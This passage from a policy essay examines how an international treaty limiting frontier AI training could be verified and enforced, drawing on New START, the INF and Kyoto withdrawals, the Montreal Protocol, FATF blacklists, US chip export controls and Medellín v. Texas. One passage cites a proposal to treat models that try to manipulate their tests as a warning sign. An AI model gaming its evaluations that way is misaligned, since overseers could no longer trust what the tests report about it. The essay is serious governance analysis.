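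Since then, limits on the two arsenals have depended on conditional statements. The Russian foreign ministry first declared that neither side had any obligations left. A week later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe it would, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. A State Department official denied that the two countries had even a "gentlemen's agreement" on this, according to *State Department Official*. In July a Russian ambassador complained that the United States was ready to load more warheads and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, but acknowledged that it had not announced an increase, the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti reported. In August the newspaper Kommersant quoted a source who said there was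 no dialogue at all.

In a joint statement from their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi committed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement sets out no steps towards limits. Putin added that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

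Each government now has to judge the other's compliance by intelligence alone (Höller, 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*). That has become harder because the treaty's ban on hiding weapons from satellites has also expired. Some checks inside the United States ended too. While the treaty lasted, the Senate required the government to report any sign that Russia planned to exceed the limits, and to certify every year that American satellites could monitor compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control group, wants Congress to restore such duties by law. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists fears that each country will now plan for the worst and load hundreds more warheads because it suspects the other of doing so (NDTV, *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*).

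### Which clauses a state may drop

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes it difficult to keep only part of a treaty. Russia has joined the Convention, and the International Court of Justice treats its main rules on breach and changed circumstances as customary law, which also binds the United States.

Under Article 57, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or every other party consents. New START contained no suspension clause, and the United States did not consent. Article 44 deals with separating clauses. If a treaty gives its parties a right to withdraw or suspend, they can normally use it only on the whole treaty. The same goes for a state that relies on grounds in the Convention itself, such as changed circumstances. It may drop particular clauses only if its grounds concern those clauses alone and three further conditions are met:

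- the rest of the treaty can operate without them;
- they were not an essential reason for the other parties to join;
- it would not be unjust to make everyone go on performing the rest.

New START's inspections would fail the second condition, since the Senate would hardly have approved the limits without a way to check them.

The important exception is Article 60, on material breach, which allows the wronged party to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part". A state that wants to keep the limits and drop the inspections therefore has a good reason to accuse another party of a breach first. Russia complained, with some basis, that it could not verify whether the United States had permanently converted certain submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted toward the limits. The United States rejected the complaint, and no tribunal had the power to decide who was right.

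Russia's other argument was weaker. Article 62 lets a state escape a treaty after a change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Relations had collapsed, but admitting an inspector involved much the same work in 2023 as in 2011. In 1997 the Court rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which had cited the political upheaval of 1989 and other changes to get out of a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia. A state also can't rely on a change it caused by violating international law, and Russia had invaded Ukraine. Even if the argument had succeeded, it would probably have suspended the whole treaty, which would have made the pledge to keep the limits a voluntary promise.

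### The same move in an AI agreement

Suppose thirty countries join an agreement with a training limit. One of them, country B, turns the inspectors away, calls them spies and promises to stay under the limit. B has no right to do this unless another party has already committed a material breach. Its refusal is probably itself a material breach, because inspections are the only reliable way for the others to know what B is training. The three responses to a material breach described earlier would each have problems here.

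| Who may respond | What they may do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part, with B alone or for everyone | A single ally of B can prevent it |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and B | It cannot lift its own training limit towards B alone |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend its own duties, in whole or in part, towards everyone | Others may do the same, and the limit collapses |

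B's closest competitor would have the best claim to be specially affected. It could bar B's inspectors from its own data centres or withhold chips that the agreement obliged it to sell. This resembles what the United States did in 2023. It is the most likely response because it takes little effort and keeps the training limit in place, but it would also leave everyone unaware of what B was doing.

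The third right is more dangerous. B could reply that keeping inspectors out changes nobody's position as long as it stays under the limit, and lawyers might argue about this for years. But a competitor that wanted to train a larger model anyway would have a respectable legal reason to begin. Soldiers can take a warhead off a missile when a treaty resumes, but a government can't be sure that it has destroyed every copy of a trained model. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, so a forbidden training run would be hard to justify as one.

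The training limit also resembles New START's warhead limit much more than its limit on launchers. Satellites can show a data centre's size, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In the nine-day run described earlier, 10,000 chips passed the MIRI draft's limit in less than three days. A country that already used such a cluster for ordinary business could do the same without building anything.

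Article 60 lets a treaty set its own consequences for a breach, and the drafters of an AI agreement should use this option. They could provide that any party that keeps inspectors out for more than a few days counts as being over the training limit, and that chip deliveries to it then stop without a vote. A great power could still refuse inspections, but it would lose the chips and could no longer claim to be a member in good standing with only a procedural dispute.

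### Leaving in answer to a breach

A wronged party can also leave. Most arms control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause like the one in the MIRI draft. The departing state has to give notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered it, but it decides for itself whether they justify leaving and doesn't need to prove that anyone broke the treaty.

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after both sides had destroyed their missiles, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of other violations. In February 2019, after years of fruitless talks, the Trump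 administration suspended its obligations, citing Russia's material breach, and at the same time gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. Russia announced its own suspension the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

Leaving the treaty was a poor way to punish Russia. If the accusation was true, Russia kept the missiles it had built illegally and could now lawfully deploy more of them. The United States could now respond with its own missiles, but it also wanted them to counter China, which the treaty had never covered. The Russian breach was therefore only part of the reason for leaving.

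Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In November 2024, while the promise was supposedly still in effect, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped the promise. Lavrov's pledge on New START is likewise conditional on US restraint.

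### Four months' notice or twelve

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how states might leave an AI agreement by surveying the exit terms of earlier treaties. Most of them concern weapons: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. The others are the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None of these treaties specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Their exit terms mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty's goal has been reached.

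| Agreement | Notice required | Who has given it |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 3 months | Nobody |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, which left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2019 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 12 months, and longer for a state at war | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | United States, twice |
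| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | |

Finke derives his four-month notice period for withdrawal from the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build. The parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four, so he chooses four. This is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

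The calculation assumes a limit about as high as one American data centre's share of a current frontier run. The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit, which an outsider could exceed within days on 10,000 chips. Those chips might fit into an existing building, and even four months' notice could then be too long. Finke cautions that construction times may shrink, especially for the smallest data centres that an agreement restricts.

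If construction did take four months, a party to the MIRI draft would have to stay under the limit for another eight after the outsider's data centre was ready. The draft can require this because it gives members other ways to deal with outsiders, from refusing them chips to bombing the site. The year is also needed for a departing state to give up its chip clusters. Finke assumes that members have no such means of stopping the outsider, and he would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

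Leaving out an exit clause would not keep a determined government in the treaty for long. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state normally can't withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But the state could still cite a material breach or changed circumstances, as Russia did. Finke thinks the sudden rise of an outside competitor might well qualify as such a change.

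A long notice period has a similar weakness. It gives the remaining parties time to prepare, but a government that expects to lose a race within months has a strong incentive to break the rules secretly before the period ends, or to stop admitting inspectors without ever giving notice.

Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties extended it by two years or agreed on conditions for loosening the limit. New START shows how convenient such a date can be for a reluctant party. Trump could simply let the treaty expire in February, without accusing Russia of anything in a formal notice, explaining which supreme interests were at stake or waiting three months.

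## The Montreal Protocol and financial blacklists: enforcement through access to markets

When Russia suspended New START, the United States retaliated by withholding data and inspections that Russia seemed to value little. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, threatens a more painful penalty, the loss of export markets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, relies on a similar threat without a treaty. Both penalties restrict access to something that nearly every country needs, and those who impose them often lose little.

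### How the ozone treaty made compliance pay

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. If only some countries had given them up, factories elsewhere could have supplied the remaining buyers. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol therefore required parties to ban CFC imports from non-parties from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. Parties later also stopped buying non-parties' refrigerators and air conditioners if they contained CFCs. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

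The threat of trade restrictions grew as more countries joined. Once the United States, Japan and the European Community were members, an exporter of appliances and cars such as South Korea risked losing its best customers by staying out. South Korea joined in 1992. Members also had an unusually strong incentive to enforce the restrictions, because chemical companies in several of them were developing substitutes, and a ban on imports protected these from cheap foreign CFCs. In the earlier condition for enforcers, B > C, the cost C was close to zero and probably negative for some governments.

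Poorer countries needed a further reason to join. The Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed additional cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries promised the money. Donors have contributed more than $4 billion, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that spends it. Few specialists doubt that the Protocol worked, although Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for environmental treaties as a group. The Protocol's parties have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

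### Help first, suspension last

Any party can start the Protocol's non-compliance procedure by writing to the secretariat with evidence against another party. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, the secretariat must send a copy to the accused party within two weeks. The secretariat can also raise a case itself, and a party can report its own breach. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

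Under UNEP's *Annex V*, the meeting can arrange money, training and technology for the violator, issue a caution, or suspend some of the violator's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and funding. Because help usually comes first, governments have a reason to admit a problem. In 2025 Israel reported that its use of one group of chemicals had exceeded its limit the year before and that it was working on a plan to return to compliance, according to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. Many cases are smaller, such as the questions about data reporting by Armenia, Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe on UNEP's agenda for the committee's 76th meeting.

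Russia was a much harder case. In 1995 its prime minister wrote on behalf of Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland that they could not stop producing and using CFCs by the 1996 deadline, and asked for more time. The committee treated the letter as a self-reported breach. That December the parties recommended foreign aid for Russia, on the condition that it provide better data and a phase-out plan. They also allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to other former Soviet states, which were not to resell them. Russia objected to the trade restriction, but the other parties adopted it.

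The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that paid for most of the conversion, followed the committee's judgment, so Russia had to satisfy the committee to keep receiving money. Foreign donors also paid to close Russia's last CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late. The parties made similar agreements with Ukraine, Azerbaijan, the Baltic states and others. Each country would count as a member in good standing while it followed its timetable, and risked losing its supplies of the chemicals if it did not.

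Victor (1996) judged, after the procedure's first six years, that the committee had already been central to managing individual cases. The Russian case supports this, though it makes the procedure look slightly more effective than it is. Russia was short of money and had no strategic use for CFCs, so aid removed the main obstacle. A government that broke an AI training limit would more likely do so because it wanted the model, and paying it to stop could cost far more than replacing refrigerator factories.

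### Who caught the CFC-11 producers

The parties were supposed to end nearly all CFC production by 2010, and they reported that they had. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that somebody was probably still making CFC-11, which is used mainly in insulating foam. Its concentration in the air fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only half as fast. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes to 67,000, although changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase.

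Montzka and colleagues considered explanations other than new production. Old foam leaks CFC-11, but the share escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years to explain the rise. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions had fallen. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, and at an observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 now also contained more of other industrial chemicals that came mostly from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was unreported new production, and they traced emissions to that region but not to a particular country.

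*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the search by combining measurements from South Korea and Japan with weather models that showed where polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The region, chiefly Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of the rest is still uncertain, partly because monitoring stations cover only some of the world.

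Public accusations came from outside government. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China as soon as the first study appeared and found that illegal use of CFC-11 was widespread among foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Reporters from *The New York Times* found similar evidence. The parties discussed the emissions at their meetings and asked experts to investigate, but no government appears to have started the formal procedure against China.

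China did the enforcing itself. Its officials inspected foam factories across the country and shut down some illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison for using the chemical. In 2021 researchers reported that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes and were back to their earlier level by 2019.

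The crackdown may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals began to fall one or two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some producers may have stopped before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. The illegal production left up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 in eastern China, much of it probably in foam that will leak for decades.

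The Chinese government had good reasons to cooperate. The profits went to small companies rather than to the state, and the Multilateral Fund had already paid China to close its CFC factories and was still financing its later phase-outs. Under an AI agreement, governments could be expected to give similar help against an unlicensed start-up, but much less against their own leading laboratories or armies. Detection would also be harder, because a training run leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure.

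### Canada leaves Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had stricter penalties on paper. A rich country that exceeded its greenhouse gas limit for 2008–2012 would have its allowance for the next period cut by 130 percent of the excess. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits. But Article 18 required an amendment before such penalties could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

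Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. Its environment minister estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before the final accounts were due. It paid no fine and lost no trade. The United States, its largest trading partner and competitor, had never ratified the protocol, so staying in would have burdened Canadian companies but not their American competitors.

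Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions target had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next commitment period, but it could avoid this penalty by withdrawing. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have faced the trade bans on non-parties, so it could not have escaped the consequences of a breach by leaving. An AI agreement likewise needs to prevent countries from escaping penalties by withdrawing.

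### A blacklist without a treaty

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. Governments commit politically, rather than by treaty, to 40 recommendations, such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and then write them into national law.

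FATF checks the results through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, visits it and judges how well its system works in practice. A country with serious gaps normally gets a year to correct them. If it fails to, FATF can place it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agree on a plan for getting off the list. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the more severe blacklist, and FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures against them.

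Once a country is listed, banks do most of the enforcement. They may have to check customers from that country more closely, and some close accounts because the checks cost more than the business is worth. They also fear their own regulators. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after drug cartels laundered money through it. A bank in London can therefore punish a foreign government without meaning to, just by trying to avoid penalties from regulators. This largely solves the free-rider problem that stops states from imposing sanctions.

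In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had found a smaller effect in bank payment data in 2016. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent didn't change. Kida and Paetzold's estimate may be too high, because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make the financing of terrorism a crime. But these laws still have to be enforced, and there is much less evidence that listing reduces the crime itself.

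FATF's lists fall mostly on countries with little influence. South Africa, Pakistan and Turkey have all been grey-listed in recent years. The United States never has, although a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns companies. China took over FATF's presidency in 2019 while its own controls were "not in order", according to *Credibility Gap* (2019), a memo from the hawkish American think tank FDD. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite Ukraine's requests. Members decide by consensus, so a few allies can block action against a powerful country. The lists also hurt innocent people, such as migrants whose money-transfer companies lose their bank accounts.

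### Wagman's model for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants to adapt FATF's system to AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Under her proposal, governments would agree on a few norms about the worst risks. Panels of public and private experts would then judge companies and states by results instead of technical procedures, which would soon become outdated. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. Shankar had earlier proposed FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*.

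Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to make it last. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she adds that the two countries should agree in advance to slow or stop specified kinds of development if certain warning signs appear. These might include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or models that try to manipulate their tests.

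Her proposal has an advantage over the MIRI draft, because governments could begin without ratification and tighten the standards later. But FATF works because banks everywhere need access to dollars and to a few financial centres. Chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers could fill the role of banks in AI if national law made them liable for serving a blacklisted developer. They would have the most leverage over countries that import computing power, and the least over the United States, where many of them are based. FATF's one-year grace period would also be useless against a training run that takes nine days.

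### Certified countries

The 2023 certification plan by Robert Trager and colleagues combines several of these ideas. The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, and each certified country would license and supervise its own developers. Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

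A country might have to apply these trade rules to keep its certificate. A supplier country that kept selling chips to an outsider would then risk losing its own access to chips and customers. This would give governments a reason to enforce the rules even when a particular sale would be profitable. Banks have a similar incentive, because a bank that ignores financial rules may lose its dealings with other banks.

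Import bans would be difficult to apply. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as certain electronics, and concluded in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. A customs officer would have the same trouble with a car designed with an uncertified model. Blocking access to the model itself is easier, at least if the developer sells it online, but it is almost impossible to keep out copies of an open model, which anyone can download.

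A ban on trade with non-parties is better suited to chips, which have few suppliers, but the incentives are less favourable than they were for CFCs. The ozone ban protected members' industries from competitors, whereas a chip ban takes customers away from members' industries and encourages those customers to build rival factories.

### Closing the market to unsafe models

Countries that make few advanced chips could use access to their consumer markets as leverage instead. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and tests before release. LaForge and Orr want these countries to bring a common plan to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international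 AI agency.

Such a group could act without American or Chinese consent, and companies might find it easier to meet one common standard everywhere than to maintain separate versions of a model. But the group would first have to agree on that standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical threshold. The others rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A developer could therefore be subject to the rules in South Korea but not in another member country.

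The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American technology and chips. The United States would find it harder to break a condition set jointly by several countries than one set by a single country, but Japan or South Korea might hesitate to defend it because they rely on American troops. Like the AI Act, the condition would also have a gap for models that a company trains and uses only internally.

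### Four years of chip controls

American chip controls are the best available test of whether a supplier would keep enforcing a trade ban, because a treaty would depend on the same officials and companies.

| Date | American decision | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | New limits on chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extends the restrictions to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the old ones | Tighter rules for other countries, to prevent resale |
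| April–August 2025 | Blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it | A truce over Chinese rare earths, and 15 percent of the revenue for the government |
| November 2025 | Suspends for a year a rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China suspends new export controls on rare earths |
| December 2025 | Announces that China may buy the stronger H200 | 25 percent of the proceeds for the government |
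| November 2026 | Tightens China's access again, including through rented data centres abroad | Sales of the H200 under licence remain possible |

In September 2026, American-led restrictions still kept the best chips from China (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). But the United States repeatedly loosened restrictions on less advanced chips in return for minerals or money. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors revealed a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

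Those concessions would matter greatly under a training limit as low as MIRI's. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so licences for 10,000 of them would be enough for the nine-day training run. A government can safely sell a rival last year's chips if its aim is to stay ahead, but not if it is trying to keep everyone below a fixed limit.

China's rare earth controls help explain the American retreat. They raised C, the burden of enforcement, for American carmakers and weapons manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI. Allies have also enforced unevenly. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under American pressure, but China still accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, mostly older types that the rules allowed.

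A treaty could make supplier states less likely to waver by requiring each to get the others' consent before issuing a licence to a violator. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The group might eventually take on this role, but its purpose is different. Russia could earn aid by closing its CFC factories, and a grey-listed country can get off the list by completing its plan. By contrast, the present controls give China little reason to limit its AI development, because doing so would not earn it access to the best American chips.

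The United States and China could bring chips into their safety talks and trade access to them for verified limits. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, advises keeping export controls out of the talks so that a trade quarrel doesn't wreck the technical work. That is sensible for exchanges about testing methods, which need no enforcement. But a binding training limit would need some penalty, and chips are the most valuable thing the United States and its partners can withhold without using force. The Associated Press reported that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, rejects such a bargain because he believes nobody could verify China's side of it. If he is right, the United States would have no sound basis for deciding when to restore the supply.

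## Medellín v. Texas and the need for domestic law

Customs officers who stop a shipment of chips apply their own country's law, even if that law exists because of a treaty. So do most of the other people who could enforce an AI agreement against a company, such as prosecutors, regulators and judges. Countries differ on whether these people can act on a treaty before the legislature has passed a statute to implement it. In the United States, the leading case is Medellín v. Texas, which concerned a convicted murderer. The police had never told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate.

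### A consular treaty and a death sentence

In 1993, José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The police who arrested him did not tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States had ratified in 1969, required them to. Texas sentenced Medellín to death. When he later argued that the police had violated the treaty, the state's courts ruled that he should have raised this at his trial or in his first appeal.

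The United States had also ratified a protocol that let parties to the consular treaty take disputes to the International Court of Justice (the World Court). Mexico sued there on behalf of 52 of its nationals. In the *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the World Court ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 of them, including Medellín, regardless of state rules on late claims, but could choose how to do so.

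President George W. Bush announced in a February 2005 memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. A week later his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, sent the UN a letter withdrawing the United States from the protocol, because Bush wanted to prevent another such judgment. The highest criminal court in Texas refused to follow either the World Court or the President, and Medellín appealed to the US Supreme Court.

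### Why the promise did not bind Texas

In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Medellín in March 2008. Nobody disputed that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with *Avena*. The disagreement was about whether a Texas judge had to apply that duty as law. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which judges apply directly, from treaties that need implementing legislation.

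Chief Justice John Roberts found no self-executing promise in the texts Medellín relied on. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions, which Roberts read as a commitment by governments to act later. The Charter's only remedy when a state doesn't comply is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The President and Senate knew when they joined that the United States could refuse to comply, and it would lose that option if American judges had to enforce the World Court's judgments automatically. Roberts added that nobody had identified a country whose courts treated those judgments as binding.

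The President's memorandum did not change the result. A President can negotiate a self-executing treaty and submit it to the Senate, or ask Congress for a statute, but he can't turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law by himself. Earlier Presidents had settled Americans' financial claims against foreign governments by agreement, and Congress had accepted this for two centuries, but none had ordered state courts to reopen criminal cases. Even a President who wanted to honour an AI treaty could face the same obstacle if no statute gave him power over the company concerned.

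Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority was looking for language that treaty drafters have no reason to include. British law nearly always requires an Act of Parliament to implement a treaty, whereas Dutch law incorporates many treaties directly, so negotiators from countries with such different systems are unlikely to agree on a clause about domestic effect. He listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, generally without any such clause. Breyer preferred to ask practical questions: whether the provision concerns private matters such as property, business or compensation for injury, whether it is precise enough for a judge to apply, and whether enforcing it would bring the courts into conflict with the President or Congress.

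Some critics go further and point out that the Constitution makes all treaties law. Ted Cruz, who argued the case for Texas, replied in a debate published by the Federalist Society that their view would mean discarding centuries of precedent (Cruz, in *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*). He is right about the precedent, but that precedent doesn't settle how clear a treaty has to be. On the day of the ruling, the commentary *Supreme Court to Bush* (2008) predicted that lawyers would cite the decision for a presumption against self-execution. Roberts denied that he was requiring specific words, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, rejected the presumption. Negotiators who want American judges to apply a clause would still be wise to say so in the treaty.

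For a limit on AI training, the two approaches would probably lead to the same result. Breyer thought promises about hostilities were a matter for politicians, and he gave the handling of nuclear material as an example of a subject courts should often leave to others. His test would help with smaller clauses, such as one entitling a dismissed whistleblower to compensation.

### The execution, and a bill that came too late

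Justice Stevens urged Texas to comply voluntarily, since a review would be a small burden. Oklahoma had already complied in May 2004, when its governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, partly because the World Court had found a violation of his rights.

Texas did not follow Oklahoma's example. On 16 July 2008 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others while the court considered a new request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. The following January the court found in *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009) that the United States had breached the order, but the finding carried no penalty.

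In 2011 another of the five, Humberto Leal García, asked the US Supreme Court to delay his execution because Congress was considering a bill to implement *Avena*. The Court refused by five votes to four, saying it had to apply the law as it stood, and Texas executed him the same day. A country that joins an AI treaty and promises to legislate later could leave its courts in a similar position for years. The treaty could avoid this by requiring each country to pass the necessary laws before ratifying.

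### A poisoned doorknob

Courts can also weaken a treaty that the legislature has implemented. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob and other property of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same Act that lets the President turn away inspectors. The Act forbids knowingly possessing or using "any chemical weapon", according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Bond pleaded guilty to two counts and then challenged the law.

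All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. The majority held that the Act did not reach a "purely local" assault because Congress had not clearly signaled that it wanted to intrude on ordinary state policing, according to a comment by the American Society of International Law. Three justices would have gone further because they thought the power to make treaties did not allow the federal government to punish Bond at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

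Their view would have threatened a 1920 precedent, in which the Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it implemented a treaty with Britain. Howe's *A narrow reading of chemical weapons ban for Bond* explains that *Bond* could have significantly limited Congress's power to implement treaties but ended in an anticlimax. The Supreme Court rarely hears arms control cases (Rietiker 2014, *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*), so the question of limits on that power may stay open for a long time.

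An AI statute would be safer than the Chemical Weapons Act on this point, because Congress can regulate developers' interstate business without relying on a treaty. But a statute that copied broad treaty language, such as a ban on "developing dangerous AI", would invite the kind of narrow reading that overturned Bond's conviction. A limit in FLOP, with a clear statement of which state laws it replaces, would leave judges less room for such a reading. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that prosecutors seldom use the Act, so the case is little evidence of how well the Act enforces the Convention.

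### What a plaintiff would have to show

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, an American company starts a training run that the treaty forbids, and the government does nothing. A campaign group that went to court would need a rule of domestic law, an injury that gives it standing, and a right to sue.

American courts can enforce a treaty rule only if it comes from a self-executing clause or a statute. Many AI clauses would fail the self-execution test because they tell governments to adopt measures, as the Council of Europe's convention does. Justice Stevens cited similar wording in a treaty on plant diseases as a clear example of a promise that needs legislation. Negotiators could instead write "no person shall train a model above the limit", but the Senate might then approve the treaty with a declaration that it isn't self-executing, as it did with a major human rights treaty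 in 1992. American lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create a crime without a statute.

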